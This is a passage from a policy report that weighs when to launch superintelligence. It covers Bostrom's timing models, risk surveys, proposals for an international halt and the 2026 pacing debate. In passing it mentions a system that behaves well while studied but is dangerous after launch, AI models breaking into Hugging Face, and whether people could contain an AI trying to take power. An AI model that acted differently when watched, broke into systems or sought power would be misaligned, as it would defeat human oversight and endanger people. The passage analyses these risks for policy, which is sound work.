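This makes the flip much smaller. People who put the risk of catastrophe at 1% and people who put it at 50% would agree to hurry towards AGI and differ only over the 16 months at the end. But the result depends on assuming a burst of progress that nearly halves the risk in those 16 months. If the risk fell by 5% a year, the same improvement would take almost 13 years (calculated for this report). The paper has no measurements to support these rates, and a system that behaves well while researchers study it could still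 be dangerous after launch.

A late pause also requires someone who is able to stop. Bostrom notes that the leading companies are only a few months apart, so a company that paused alone for 1.3 years would probably lose its lead. He also warns that a badly designed pause could backfire.

### Letting test results set the date

The planner in these models knows the risk, but the planner in Bostrom's testing model starts by giving equal weight to seven possible values between 1% and 99%, which average 50%. Researchers run a test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. The chance that a system fails the test equals its current risk, so a system with a 90% risk usually fails and one with a 10% risk usually passes. After each result, the planner revises the weights and decides whether to launch or keep waiting.

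The best plan now makes the launch date depend on test results. Suppose AGI is available today and the same burst of progress follows. The planner launches after 1.4 years on average if the true starting risk is 1%, and after 4.9 years if it is 50%. Without tests, the planner must choose one date for every case, and the best choice is to launch after 3.9 years. Testing lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6% and raises the expected value of the outcome by 3.6%.

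Tests can also bring the launch forward. In a scenario with faster progress after the initial burst, they shorten the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2, and the planner accepts a slightly higher average risk. Tests are worth least, 0.06%, when the launch comes after 20 years in which risk falls by 10% a year. By then, even a system that started with a 99% risk has a risk of about 12%, so a bad test result has little effect on the plan.

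Bostrom says the gains look small partly because he assumes tests are infrequent and too weak to reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. He adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to base their decision on the results.

### When a better estimate is worth paying for

Better forecasts are valuable for the same reason tests are. The next table, calculated for this report, is for a planner who gives equal weight to two estimates and could find out which is right before choosing a launch date. The calculations use the simple timing model with 10% yearly progress and no discounting. The last column assumes that the risk stays the same while people wait for the answer.

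| The two estimates | Best plan without the answer | Gain in life expectancy from the answer | Longest delay worth accepting to get it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% and 5% | Launch at once | None | None |
| 0.1% and 20% | Launch at once | 5 months | 5 days |
| 0.1% and 50% | Wait 2.8 years | 90 years | 3 years and 4 months |

Learning whether the risk is 0.1% or 5% does not help decide when to launch, because the best plan is to launch at once in either case. Knowing which estimate is right helps with that decision only when the two lead to clearly different launch dates. It could still matter for other decisions, such as how much to spend on safety research.

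Alex Bates makes a broader case for finding out in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay for a forecasting contest. Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk to estimate the probability of each of six steps towards a catastrophe. The steps included safe systems being harder to build than unsafe ones, and a power-seeking system being able to gain enough power to disempower humanity. Multiplying the average estimates gives a risk of 18.7%.

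Bates then drew one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six together and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were at 50% or more. One very low answer makes the whole product low, however high the others are. The geometric mean, which gives low results more influence than an ordinary average, was 1.6%.

Bates concludes that society should prepare separate plans for a high-risk world and a low-risk world, and spend much more on finding out which one we live in. In a high-risk world, people might give up much of AI's economic benefit for safety. In a low-risk world, they could treat AI more like natural pandemics, with light precautions and a large response if something goes wrong. Bates estimates that knowing which world we live in could save trillions of dollars on unnecessary defences. The survey answers suggest that the most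 useful question to study is whether people could contain an AI that tried to take power.

The percentages are weak evidence because they reflect the beliefs of a small group of interested people. Bates also warns that the method is unreliable if the answers are linked, for example if people who are pessimistic about one step tend to be pessimistic about the others. Such links would make very low and very high results more common, which would strengthen the case for finding out the actual risk. For a decision that people must make today, the ordinary average is still a better guide than 1.6%.

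Learning the true risk before launch can be valuable even when a high risk is unlikely. If there is a 95% chance that the risk is 3% and a 5% chance that it is 50%, the average is 5.35%, and the best plan in the timing model is to launch at once. Knowing the true risk beforehand would add about ten years to life expectancy and would be worth delaying the launch by up to four months (calculated for this report).

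Bates thinks that for many other policies it hardly matters whether the risk is 1%, 10% or 100%, because so many cheap and effective measures still lack funding, but this argument does not help anyone choose a launch date.

### Whether the launch would ever come

A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* suspected that following the model would mean postponing the launch forever. The commenter argued that if the model's optimal wait is three years today, it will be another three years when someone runs the model again next year, because the model counts only the people alive when it is run.

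This objection fails if safety research progresses as expected. If the expected progress is 10% a year, then after one year the risk is a tenth lower and the remaining wait is exactly one year shorter. Births and deaths don't change the threshold as long as the average mortality rate stays the same.

A planner who keeps expecting progress that never comes could postpone the launch forever. If the risk of catastrophe starts at 50% and the planner expects it to fall by 10% a year, the best wait is 9.4 years. If the risk were still 50% a year later and the planner's forecast were unchanged, the best wait would again be 9.4 years. The planner should eventually conclude that research isn't working, and should then launch at once if there is no discounting but never launch if the discount rate is 3%.

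Bostrom describes two other ways that people might postpone the launch indefinitely. They might keep putting it off a little longer, like a swimmer reluctant to get into cold water. Or the people in charge might always be healthy and fairly young, so each new group has its own reasons to wait. He thinks competition would probably prevent indefinite delay, but worries more about it if there is a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion.

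### People not yet born

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom's calculation leaves out everyone who might live in the future. In Bostrom's model, the death of everyone now alive is no worse if it also means that nobody else will ever be born. A critic in the online discussion called this view sociopathic as a basis for public decisions, and said it would have led earlier generations to risk humanity's survival for a slim chance of immortality.

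Bostrom answered that he sees the person-affecting view as only one part of a more complicated ethics, though one worth studying separately, and that he left the interests of future generations for later work. In 2003 he found that very long delays can be justified if those interests count fully. He also argued that governments act more as if they care about existing citizens than about everyone who might ever live. The critic replied that governments can care less about the future and still regard human extinction as a disaster.

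The model partly accounts for parents' concern for their children, because it counts living children as much as anyone else. Bostrom accepts that grandparents might want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but younger people might want an earlier one for their parents' sake, and he expects the two effects to roughly cancel out. This argument doesn't cover people's wish to have descendants after they die.

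Another commenter under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* tested how a modest concern for future generations would change the results. The commenter let people delay the launch until they had given up 10% of their life expectancy. With a 20% risk of catastrophe that falls by 10% a year, the best wait rises from 8 months to 11 years, and an immediate launch is no longer best in any case in the table.

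The test is crude because it requires people to give up the same share no matter how little safety they gain. At a 0.1% risk, years of delay would protect future generations from an already tiny danger. The table below, calculated for this report, instead assigns a fixed value to future generations' lives. It assumes that a catastrophe would destroy all of that value, that future generations lose nothing from the delay, and that the risk falls by 10% a year.

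| Value of future generations, compared with the 1,400 years each person now alive could gain | Highest risk at which to launch at once | Best wait from 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 19% | 9.4 years |
| Equal | 10% | 17 years |
| 10 times as much | 2.1% | 39 years |
| 100 times as much | 0.23% | 67 years |

If the risk of catastrophe is 50%, even limited concern for the future makes a large difference to the best launch time. At 0.1%, launching at once remains best until future generations count for about 230 times as much as everything that people now alive could gain. A full longtermist might give them far more weight, and would then wait at 0.1% too. For everyone else, concern for the future widens the gap between the best launch times at 0.1% and 50%.

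### Preferences and consent

Häggström also objects that the model measures people's wellbeing and ignores most of what they want. He guesses, without a survey to support it, that few ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. If he is right, launching at a 5% risk because it raises life expectancy would override what most people want.

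Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubles their remaining life or kills them immediately. To account for this reluctance to gamble, he uses estimates from health economics to value each extra year of life less than the one before. With a starting risk of 50%, a 3% discount rate, 10% yearly safety progress and a life twice as good after success, this lengthens the best wait before launch from 6.7 years to 8.4. Like the risk aversion coefficient, those estimates come from ordinary choices and may not fit a risk of extinction.

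Like Jones's models, the launch-or-never calculation treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a random 97%. A commenter objected that almost everyone would refuse to kill that many people so that the rest could live for 1,400 years, even though that would leave survivors who could have children. Bostrom's reply appealed to values that the model leaves out. He said that killing people may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to progress is not, even if the outcomes score the same, and that choosing who dies at random would make people's lives very unequal.

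Consent is a separate problem. Häggström would require the informed agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launched a superintelligence. Bostrom replied to a similar criticism that the patient in the surgery analogy presumably makes the final decision, and that an analysis can inform the choice whoever makes it. He expects the actual process to be less than fully legitimate.

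A vote on when to launch would divide people by age. If safety progress cuts the risk by a tenth each year and future years of life aren't discounted, someone with ten years left to live should accept an immediate launch at any risk up to 48%, while someone with 60 years left should accept at most 13% (calculated for this report). At a 50% risk, the older person would wait about four months and the younger person nearly 13 years. At 0.1%, both would launch immediately. Bostrom adds that people who are sick or poor also have less to lose from an early launch, so a society that gives extra weight to the worst off should launch sooner.

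Häggström accuses Bostrom of setting up a "motte-and-bailey", which means letting readers take away a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim would be that the world should hurry, and the modest one would be that the paper only works out what follows from one moral view. Bostrom conceded to another critic that people may well quote the paper in this way. His disclaimers are clear, but some of the paper's boldest sentences, including the one about surgery, leave out the condition that only people now alive count.

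### How much the medicine has to achieve

Several readers called the 1,400 years arbitrary, and Bostrom agreed that he chose it mainly as an illustration. The exact number matters little once future years are discounted. At a 3% discount rate, even an endless life would raise the launch-or-never cutoff only from 44% to 45%.

Whether superintelligence would extend life dramatically at all matters much more. If survivors live 60 years instead of 1,400, and the risk falls by 10% a year, the highest risk at which an immediate launch is best drops from 19% to 6.4%. The best wait from a starting risk of 50% rises from 9.4 years to almost 20. But at a 0.1% risk, an immediate launch would be best even if it added only 11 weeks to the average life. All these figures are this report's own calculations, without discounting.

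A breakthrough against ageing might also come without superintelligence. One critic complained that the paper models AI safety in great detail but never estimates how likely this is. Bostrom answered that such a breakthrough would justify a much longer wait, but that progress has been slow and new treatments might be too expensive for most of the world.

His tables indicate the size of the effect. Suppose AGI is available today and mortality falls immediately, without a launch, to the level that superintelligence would achieve. In the scenario with the burst of progress and a starting risk of 50%, the best wait rises from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 14.9 if the discount rate is 1.5% instead of 3%. With a starting risk of 1%, it rises from zero to about one month, or to less than four months at the lower discount rate. People would still have some reason to launch because the model assumes that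 life after launch is twice as good.

All these figures assume that everyone gets the medicine. A commenter asked what would happen if only 3,000 billionaires got it. Average life expectancy would then barely change. In the launch-or-never calculation, launching at a 50% risk raises the average if at least about 3% of people get the 1,400 years, while at a 0.1% risk one person in 34,000 is enough (calculated for this report). Everyone else would face the same chance of death and gain nothing. Bostrom discusses who would prefer an early or a late launch, but sets aside who would share in the benefits.

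## An enforced international halt

A country that wants to wait before launching superintelligence needs its rivals to wait too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. The paper therefore proposes a worldwide halt.

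Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose best-known members are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. According to Bostrom, they want governments to indefinitely ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. They still seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

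### What the proposals would ban

Under MIRI's draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states and run its executive council. Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a hundredth of the threshold for California's reporting law. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The limit is low even by 2025 standards. DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computation to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about five times as much. People could keep using existing models.

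Enforcement would depend mostly on chips, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised ones. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips using supply-chain records, electricity consumption, inspections and whistleblowers. Officials would track new chips from the factory.

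The treaty would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or undermines the monitoring. Better algorithms cut the computing needed to reach a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year, so a limit on computing alone would soon stop working. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, few enough that governments could check on them through interviews and intelligence work. Self-driving cars and other specialised uses of AI would remain legal.

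Countries that stayed out or cheated would face export controls, sanctions and visa bans. If those failed, members could use other means to disrupt the work. The draft compares such disruption with past interventions against violations of arms-control agreements, which suggests it could include sabotage or force.

The halt could last for decades. Governments might lift it once researchers had spent years solving AI alignment problems and agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, imposing costs on industry and creating some opportunities for authoritarian rule.

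The other well-known proposal is a single sentence that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that people can do so safely and controllably. More than 71,000 people have signed. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, the political strategist Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton among them. The proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the ban or how far below superintelligence developers would have to stop, so signers could want very different treaties.

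### The 2026 debate

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. They wanted the option to slow down but did not call for a slowdown yet.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that AI companies must improve their models more slowly, because AI has begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. He wants outside evaluators inside every leading company, coordination among companies in democracies, and agreements with authoritarian governments where possible. He thinks spending an extra year or two on alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

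ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also called for slower development, but that President Trump pushed back. Martin's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* warns that the companies' competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. The public seems more willing, as a poll quoted in josefely's *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (2026) found that 64% of American adults think AI is developing too fast. Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) on behalf of the Future of Life Institute welcomed world leaders' calls for restraint at the United Nations later in September, but asked for practical solutions.

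At the end of November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes companies can build it safely. He supports delays that fall short of a halt. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new leading model to improve later ones. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, adds that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic is delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

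Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares this to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 when he ought to stop. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, try hard to reach a deal with China, and resume slowly only if China seemed determined to race.

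| Proposal | What would stop | Who would enforce it | When it would end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scher and colleagues | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | A coalition led by the United States and China | After years of success in alignment research, perhaps decades |
| Future of Life Institute | Development of superintelligence | Not stated | With scientific consensus and public support |
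| Lifland | AI research and development | The United States, then an agreement with China | When an agreement replaces it, or if talks fail |
| Amodei | Use of a new model to improve later ones | Anthropic now, the law later | After 14 days now, 60 to 90 days under the law |

People who support a global pause also disagree about whether one company should stop alone. The writer Scott Alexander opposes campaigns that focus on such unilateral pauses. Zvi (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, replies that people helping to build something that might kill everyone need a very good reason not to stop. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, suggests that a company could stop its research on new capabilities, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody follows.

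### What a year's delay has to achieve

Worldwide, 170,000 people die each day, which adds up to 62 million a year, or 0.76% of humanity. Suppose a successful superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths from the day of its launch. Then 0.76% of humanity would die during a one-year delay, so the delay would save more lives than it lost only if it lowered the risk of extinction from launching superintelligence by more than 0.76 percentage points.

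The table shows what share of the risk a one-year delay must remove to break even. The last column assumes that superintelligence would prevent only a tenth of deaths, which lowers the required reduction to 0.076 points. Unless a source is named, the calculations in this section are illustrative and were made for this report.

| Extinction risk without the delay | Share to remove if AI would prevent all deaths | Share to remove if AI would prevent a tenth of them |
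| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | Impossible | About three-quarters |
| 1% | About three-quarters | A thirteenth |
| 5% | A seventh | One part in 66 |
| 10% | A thirteenth | One part in 130 |
| 50% | One part in 66 | One part in 660 |

If superintelligence would prevent all deaths, no one-year delay can save lives on balance when the risk is below 0.76%, because even removing the whole danger would save too few people. At 50%, the delay has to remove only a small part of the danger. (The calculation slightly overstates the cost of waiting, since some people who die during the year would have died in the catastrophe anyway. Allowing for them lowers the required reduction to 0.69 points at a 10% risk and 0.38 points at 50%.)

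A treaty that lasts for decades has to achieve much more than a shorter one. At today's death rate, the longer a halt lasts, the higher the risk of catastrophe must be for the halt to save lives on balance, even if it removes the danger completely.

| Length of halt | Lowest risk if AI would prevent all deaths | Lowest risk if AI would prevent a tenth of them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 0.76% | 0.076% |
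| 5 years | 3.8% | 0.38% |
| 10 years | 7.6% | 0.76% |
| 30 years | 23% | 2.3% |

Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to motivate the treaty they propose. If AI medicine would prevent all deaths, a 10% risk justifies a halt of at most about 13 years. If it would prevent a tenth of them, the same risk could justify a halt of 30 years or more. Someone who agrees that the risk is 10% but opposes a long halt may expect AI medicine to prevent more deaths than supporters of a long halt do.

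Amodei's extra year or two passes this test on his own estimates. According to Scher and colleagues, he has put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10% to 25%. If that meant extinction, a two-year delay would have to remove between 6% and 15% of the risk, and he expects it to remove far more. His case against a longer halt must therefore depend on an argument about China or a belief that the extra years would add little safety.

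A smaller reduction in risk can justify delay if we count years of life instead of lives. Most people who die in a given year are old. If medicine gave each of them ten more years, while extinction would take 40 years from the average person, a one-year delay would break even if it reduced the risk of extinction by only 0.19 percentage points. But if the medicine restored everyone to youth and gave them Bostrom's 1,400 years, an old person would lose as many years by dying as anyone else, and the required reduction would return to 0.76 points.

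Bostrom's timing model overstates the harm of short delays. He gives people an average of 40 more years of life by assuming that 2.5% of them die each year from the start, more than three times the actual rate. With safety progress of 10% a year and no discounting, an immediate launch is best in his model if the risk is below 19%. Using the actual death rate lowers that threshold to about 6%.

Counting future people would change the answer most. If they count for ten times as much as everyone now alive, the required reduction in risk falls from 0.76 percentage points to 0.07, and if they count for 100 times as much, it falls to 0.0075. In the second case, a one-year delay could be worthwhile even at a 0.1% risk if it removed about a thirteenth of that risk.

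### Rules meant to hold at any probability

Some advocates of precaution would rather not make these calculations, because nobody can measure the probability of an AI catastrophe. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, replies to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that the probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy. Tokson recommends maximin, the rule of choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Under this rule, if a new technology carries a nontrivial risk of catastrophe and regulation would reduce it, regulation is justified without waiting for better probability estimates.

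Maximin supports a halt only if its worst outcome is better than extinction, but a halt could end in extinction too. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country might secretly build superintelligence despite the treaty, and that it is hard to predict how well enforcement would work. Halting and not halting then have the same worst outcome, so maximin gives no reason to prefer either. Choosing the policy that makes extinction less likely would require the probabilities that maximin was supposed to make unnecessary.

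A halt could also cause a catastrophe short of extinction. If enforcing it brought a 0.2% chance of a war that killed half of humanity, the expected loss of life would be the same as from a 0.1% chance of extinction. If the risk from AI is 0.1%, a halt that removed all of it would then save no lives on balance, even before counting the medical advances lost to the halt. If the risk is 50%, the expected deaths from war would offset only 1/500 of the benefit.

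Tokson uses maximin to defend modest rules such as California's vetoed SB 1047, but accepts that regulation would be unjustified if officials judged that the lost benefits probably outweighed the harms. That concession is sensible, but it means officials must again weigh benefits against harms. The word "nontrivial" also implies a minimum probability but leaves it undefined.

The precautionary principle in international law has a similar purpose. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) bases its argument on the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". The declaration concerns the environment, but the paper argues that the principle now applies more widely and, together with the right to life, obliges states to regulate AI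 because of the risk of extinction.

The legal status of the precautionary principle is unsettled. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel noted that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as a general principle of international law. Lawyers also disagree about whether it requires states to act or only permits them to. A stronger version reverses the burden of proof, so that developers would have to prove a product is safe before selling it. Druzin and colleagues favour this version for AI, and would keep products off the market until people fully understand their possible harms. Applied strictly, this would ban advanced AI at almost any probability of catastrophe, since nobody fully understands these systems. Druzin and colleagues accept that the stronger version lacks sufficient international support. In 2010 the International Court of Justice declined to read a reversed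 burden of proof into a treaty between Argentina and Uruguay.

Cass Sunstein objects that a strong precautionary principle is paralysing, because regulation, inaction and everything in between can cause harm. A halt that became permanent might deprive billions of people of longer lives, which would also be serious and irreversible harm. Sunstein does support an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle", with a large margin of safety, for dangers that nobody can assign a probability to, but he wants governments to achieve that safety at the lowest cost. Druzin and colleagues point out that this differs from weighing costs against benefits. Sunstein's principle still counts against a halt if cheaper measures would make people equally safe, which is more likely if the danger is small.

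Another approach is to set a fixed limit on the risk. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors proposed keeping it below 0.001% a century. Every estimate from 0.1% to 50% is at least 100 times that limit, so the standard gives everyone in the range the same advice, which is not to proceed yet. If applied to AI alone, however, it doesn't account for the deaths AI could have prevented during the wait. Lowering the risk from 0.1% to 0.001% saves about 8 million lives in expectation, which is as many people as die in 48 days. If AI would prevent all deaths, waiting more than 48 days to meet the standard would lose more lives than it saves.

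A world that halted AI might not meet the same standard either. Ord estimates a 3% risk from engineered pandemics alone over the next century. If safe AI would lower that risk by more than a thirtieth, it would improve humanity's chance of survival by more than a 0.1% risk from AI would reduce it. Scher and colleagues argue that regulators in industries such as nuclear power demand strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely than 10%. That comparison is a good reason to find a 10% risk alarming, but it is much weaker at 0.1%, and it leaves out the benefits of AI that people would lose during a halt.

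### Harms that do not shrink when the risk is low

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Many would be equally harmful if AI turned out to be almost perfectly safe:

- A government could build a powerful control apparatus to enforce the pause, and then drift towards totalitarian rule.
- The loss of AI investment could cause a recession, and people who expect no growth may fight harder over what exists.
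- Countries could accuse each other of cheating, and the dispute could lead to conflict.
- An exemption for national security could move AI work into the military, with less public oversight and a greater risk of coups.
- People would remain exposed for longer to engineered diseases and other dangers that better AI could help them resist.

Other harms on the list matter more the more dangerous AI is. If chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, developers may make a sudden and risky leap when it ends. Work may also move to less cautious countries. If the pause comes too early and nothing goes wrong, people may refuse to pause again when they need to. Doubling the risk of catastrophe would add 0.1 percentage points if the risk started at 0.1%, but 10 points if it started at 10%.

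The risk that a halt becomes permanent is more serious when AI is safer, because people then lose more by never building it. If AI would raise life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400 and launching it carries a 0.1% risk of extinction, a 1% chance of a permanent halt is as bad for people now alive as 0.97 percentage points of extinction risk. That is nearly ten times the risk the halt was meant to prevent. At a 50% risk, the same chance is only as bad as 0.47 points. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, expects even a temporary pause to frighten investors so badly that AI progress would be hard to restart, and argues that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk.

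Scher and colleagues answer the worry about totalitarian rule by arguing that the present course is worse. If a company builds a superintelligence that obeys its owners, they argue, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. Someone who thinks extinction unlikely can accept this argument. But it applies only if controllable superintelligence is likely to arrive soon and to stay in a few hands, and critics of a halt may reject either assumption.

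Not every pause carries all of these dangers. Bostrom is least worried about a leading developer pausing while it is ahead, because the pause ends when a competitor catches up. An international ban with inspections might prevent a secret military race, but it is the kind of pause most likely to become permanent, since the work could not continue anywhere. He sees more promise in a limited agreement in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors confirm that their biggest AI centres are idle.

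### Why a halt may appeal at 95% and research at 5%

Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes safety progress, which makes powerful AI less dangerous to build, from capability restraint, which keeps people from building it too soon. A research programme provides safety progress, while a halt provides capability restraint. Someone who puts the risk at 95% usually thinks safety progress will come too late. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Problem* (2024) predicts an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. Scher and colleagues doubt that companies could prevent this by having AI do the alignment research, since early systems may be too weak to solve the problem and stronger ones too dangerous to trust.

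On this view, research that would fail before the launch might succeed if researchers had 30 years. Someone who puts the risk at 5% expects researchers to solve most of the problem in time anyway, so they would see a long halt as mostly postponing a success.

The next table compares an immediate launch with two policies. A research programme cuts the risk of catastrophe by 10% without delay. A 30-year halt cuts the risk by 95%, but 23% of people now alive die during it. The figures show the share of people now alive who would survive to benefit from AI, assuming it prevents all later deaths.

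| Extinction risk if launched now | Launch now | Research without delay | 30-year halt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 77% |
| 5% | 95% | 95.5% | 77% |
| 50% | 50% | 53% | 74% |
| 95% | 5% | 5.5% | 40% |

The halt becomes better than the research programme once the risk of catastrophe reaches about 26%. At a 5% risk, research adds about half a percentage point and the halt loses 18 points. At 95%, research still adds about half a point, but the halt gains 35.

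The result for 50% is less secure than the one for 95% because it depends on how much researchers learn during the halt. If 30 years of work only halved the odds of catastrophe, the halt would save 51% of people at a starting risk of 50%, slightly fewer than the research programme. At 95% it would still save 7%, more than either alternative. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of powerful ones. A ban on training stronger models could slow progress for the same reason, although researchers could still study existing models.

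The case for a halt also depends on whether it would last. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 95% but expects China or a secret project to break the treaty within a few years may have to fall back on research, even if it has only a slim chance of success. Someone who puts the risk at 5% may prefer the halt if they expect little from AI medicine. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the risk at which the halt becomes better than research falls from 26% to 2.7%. At a 0.1% risk, the research programme is still the better choice under either assumption about AI medicine.
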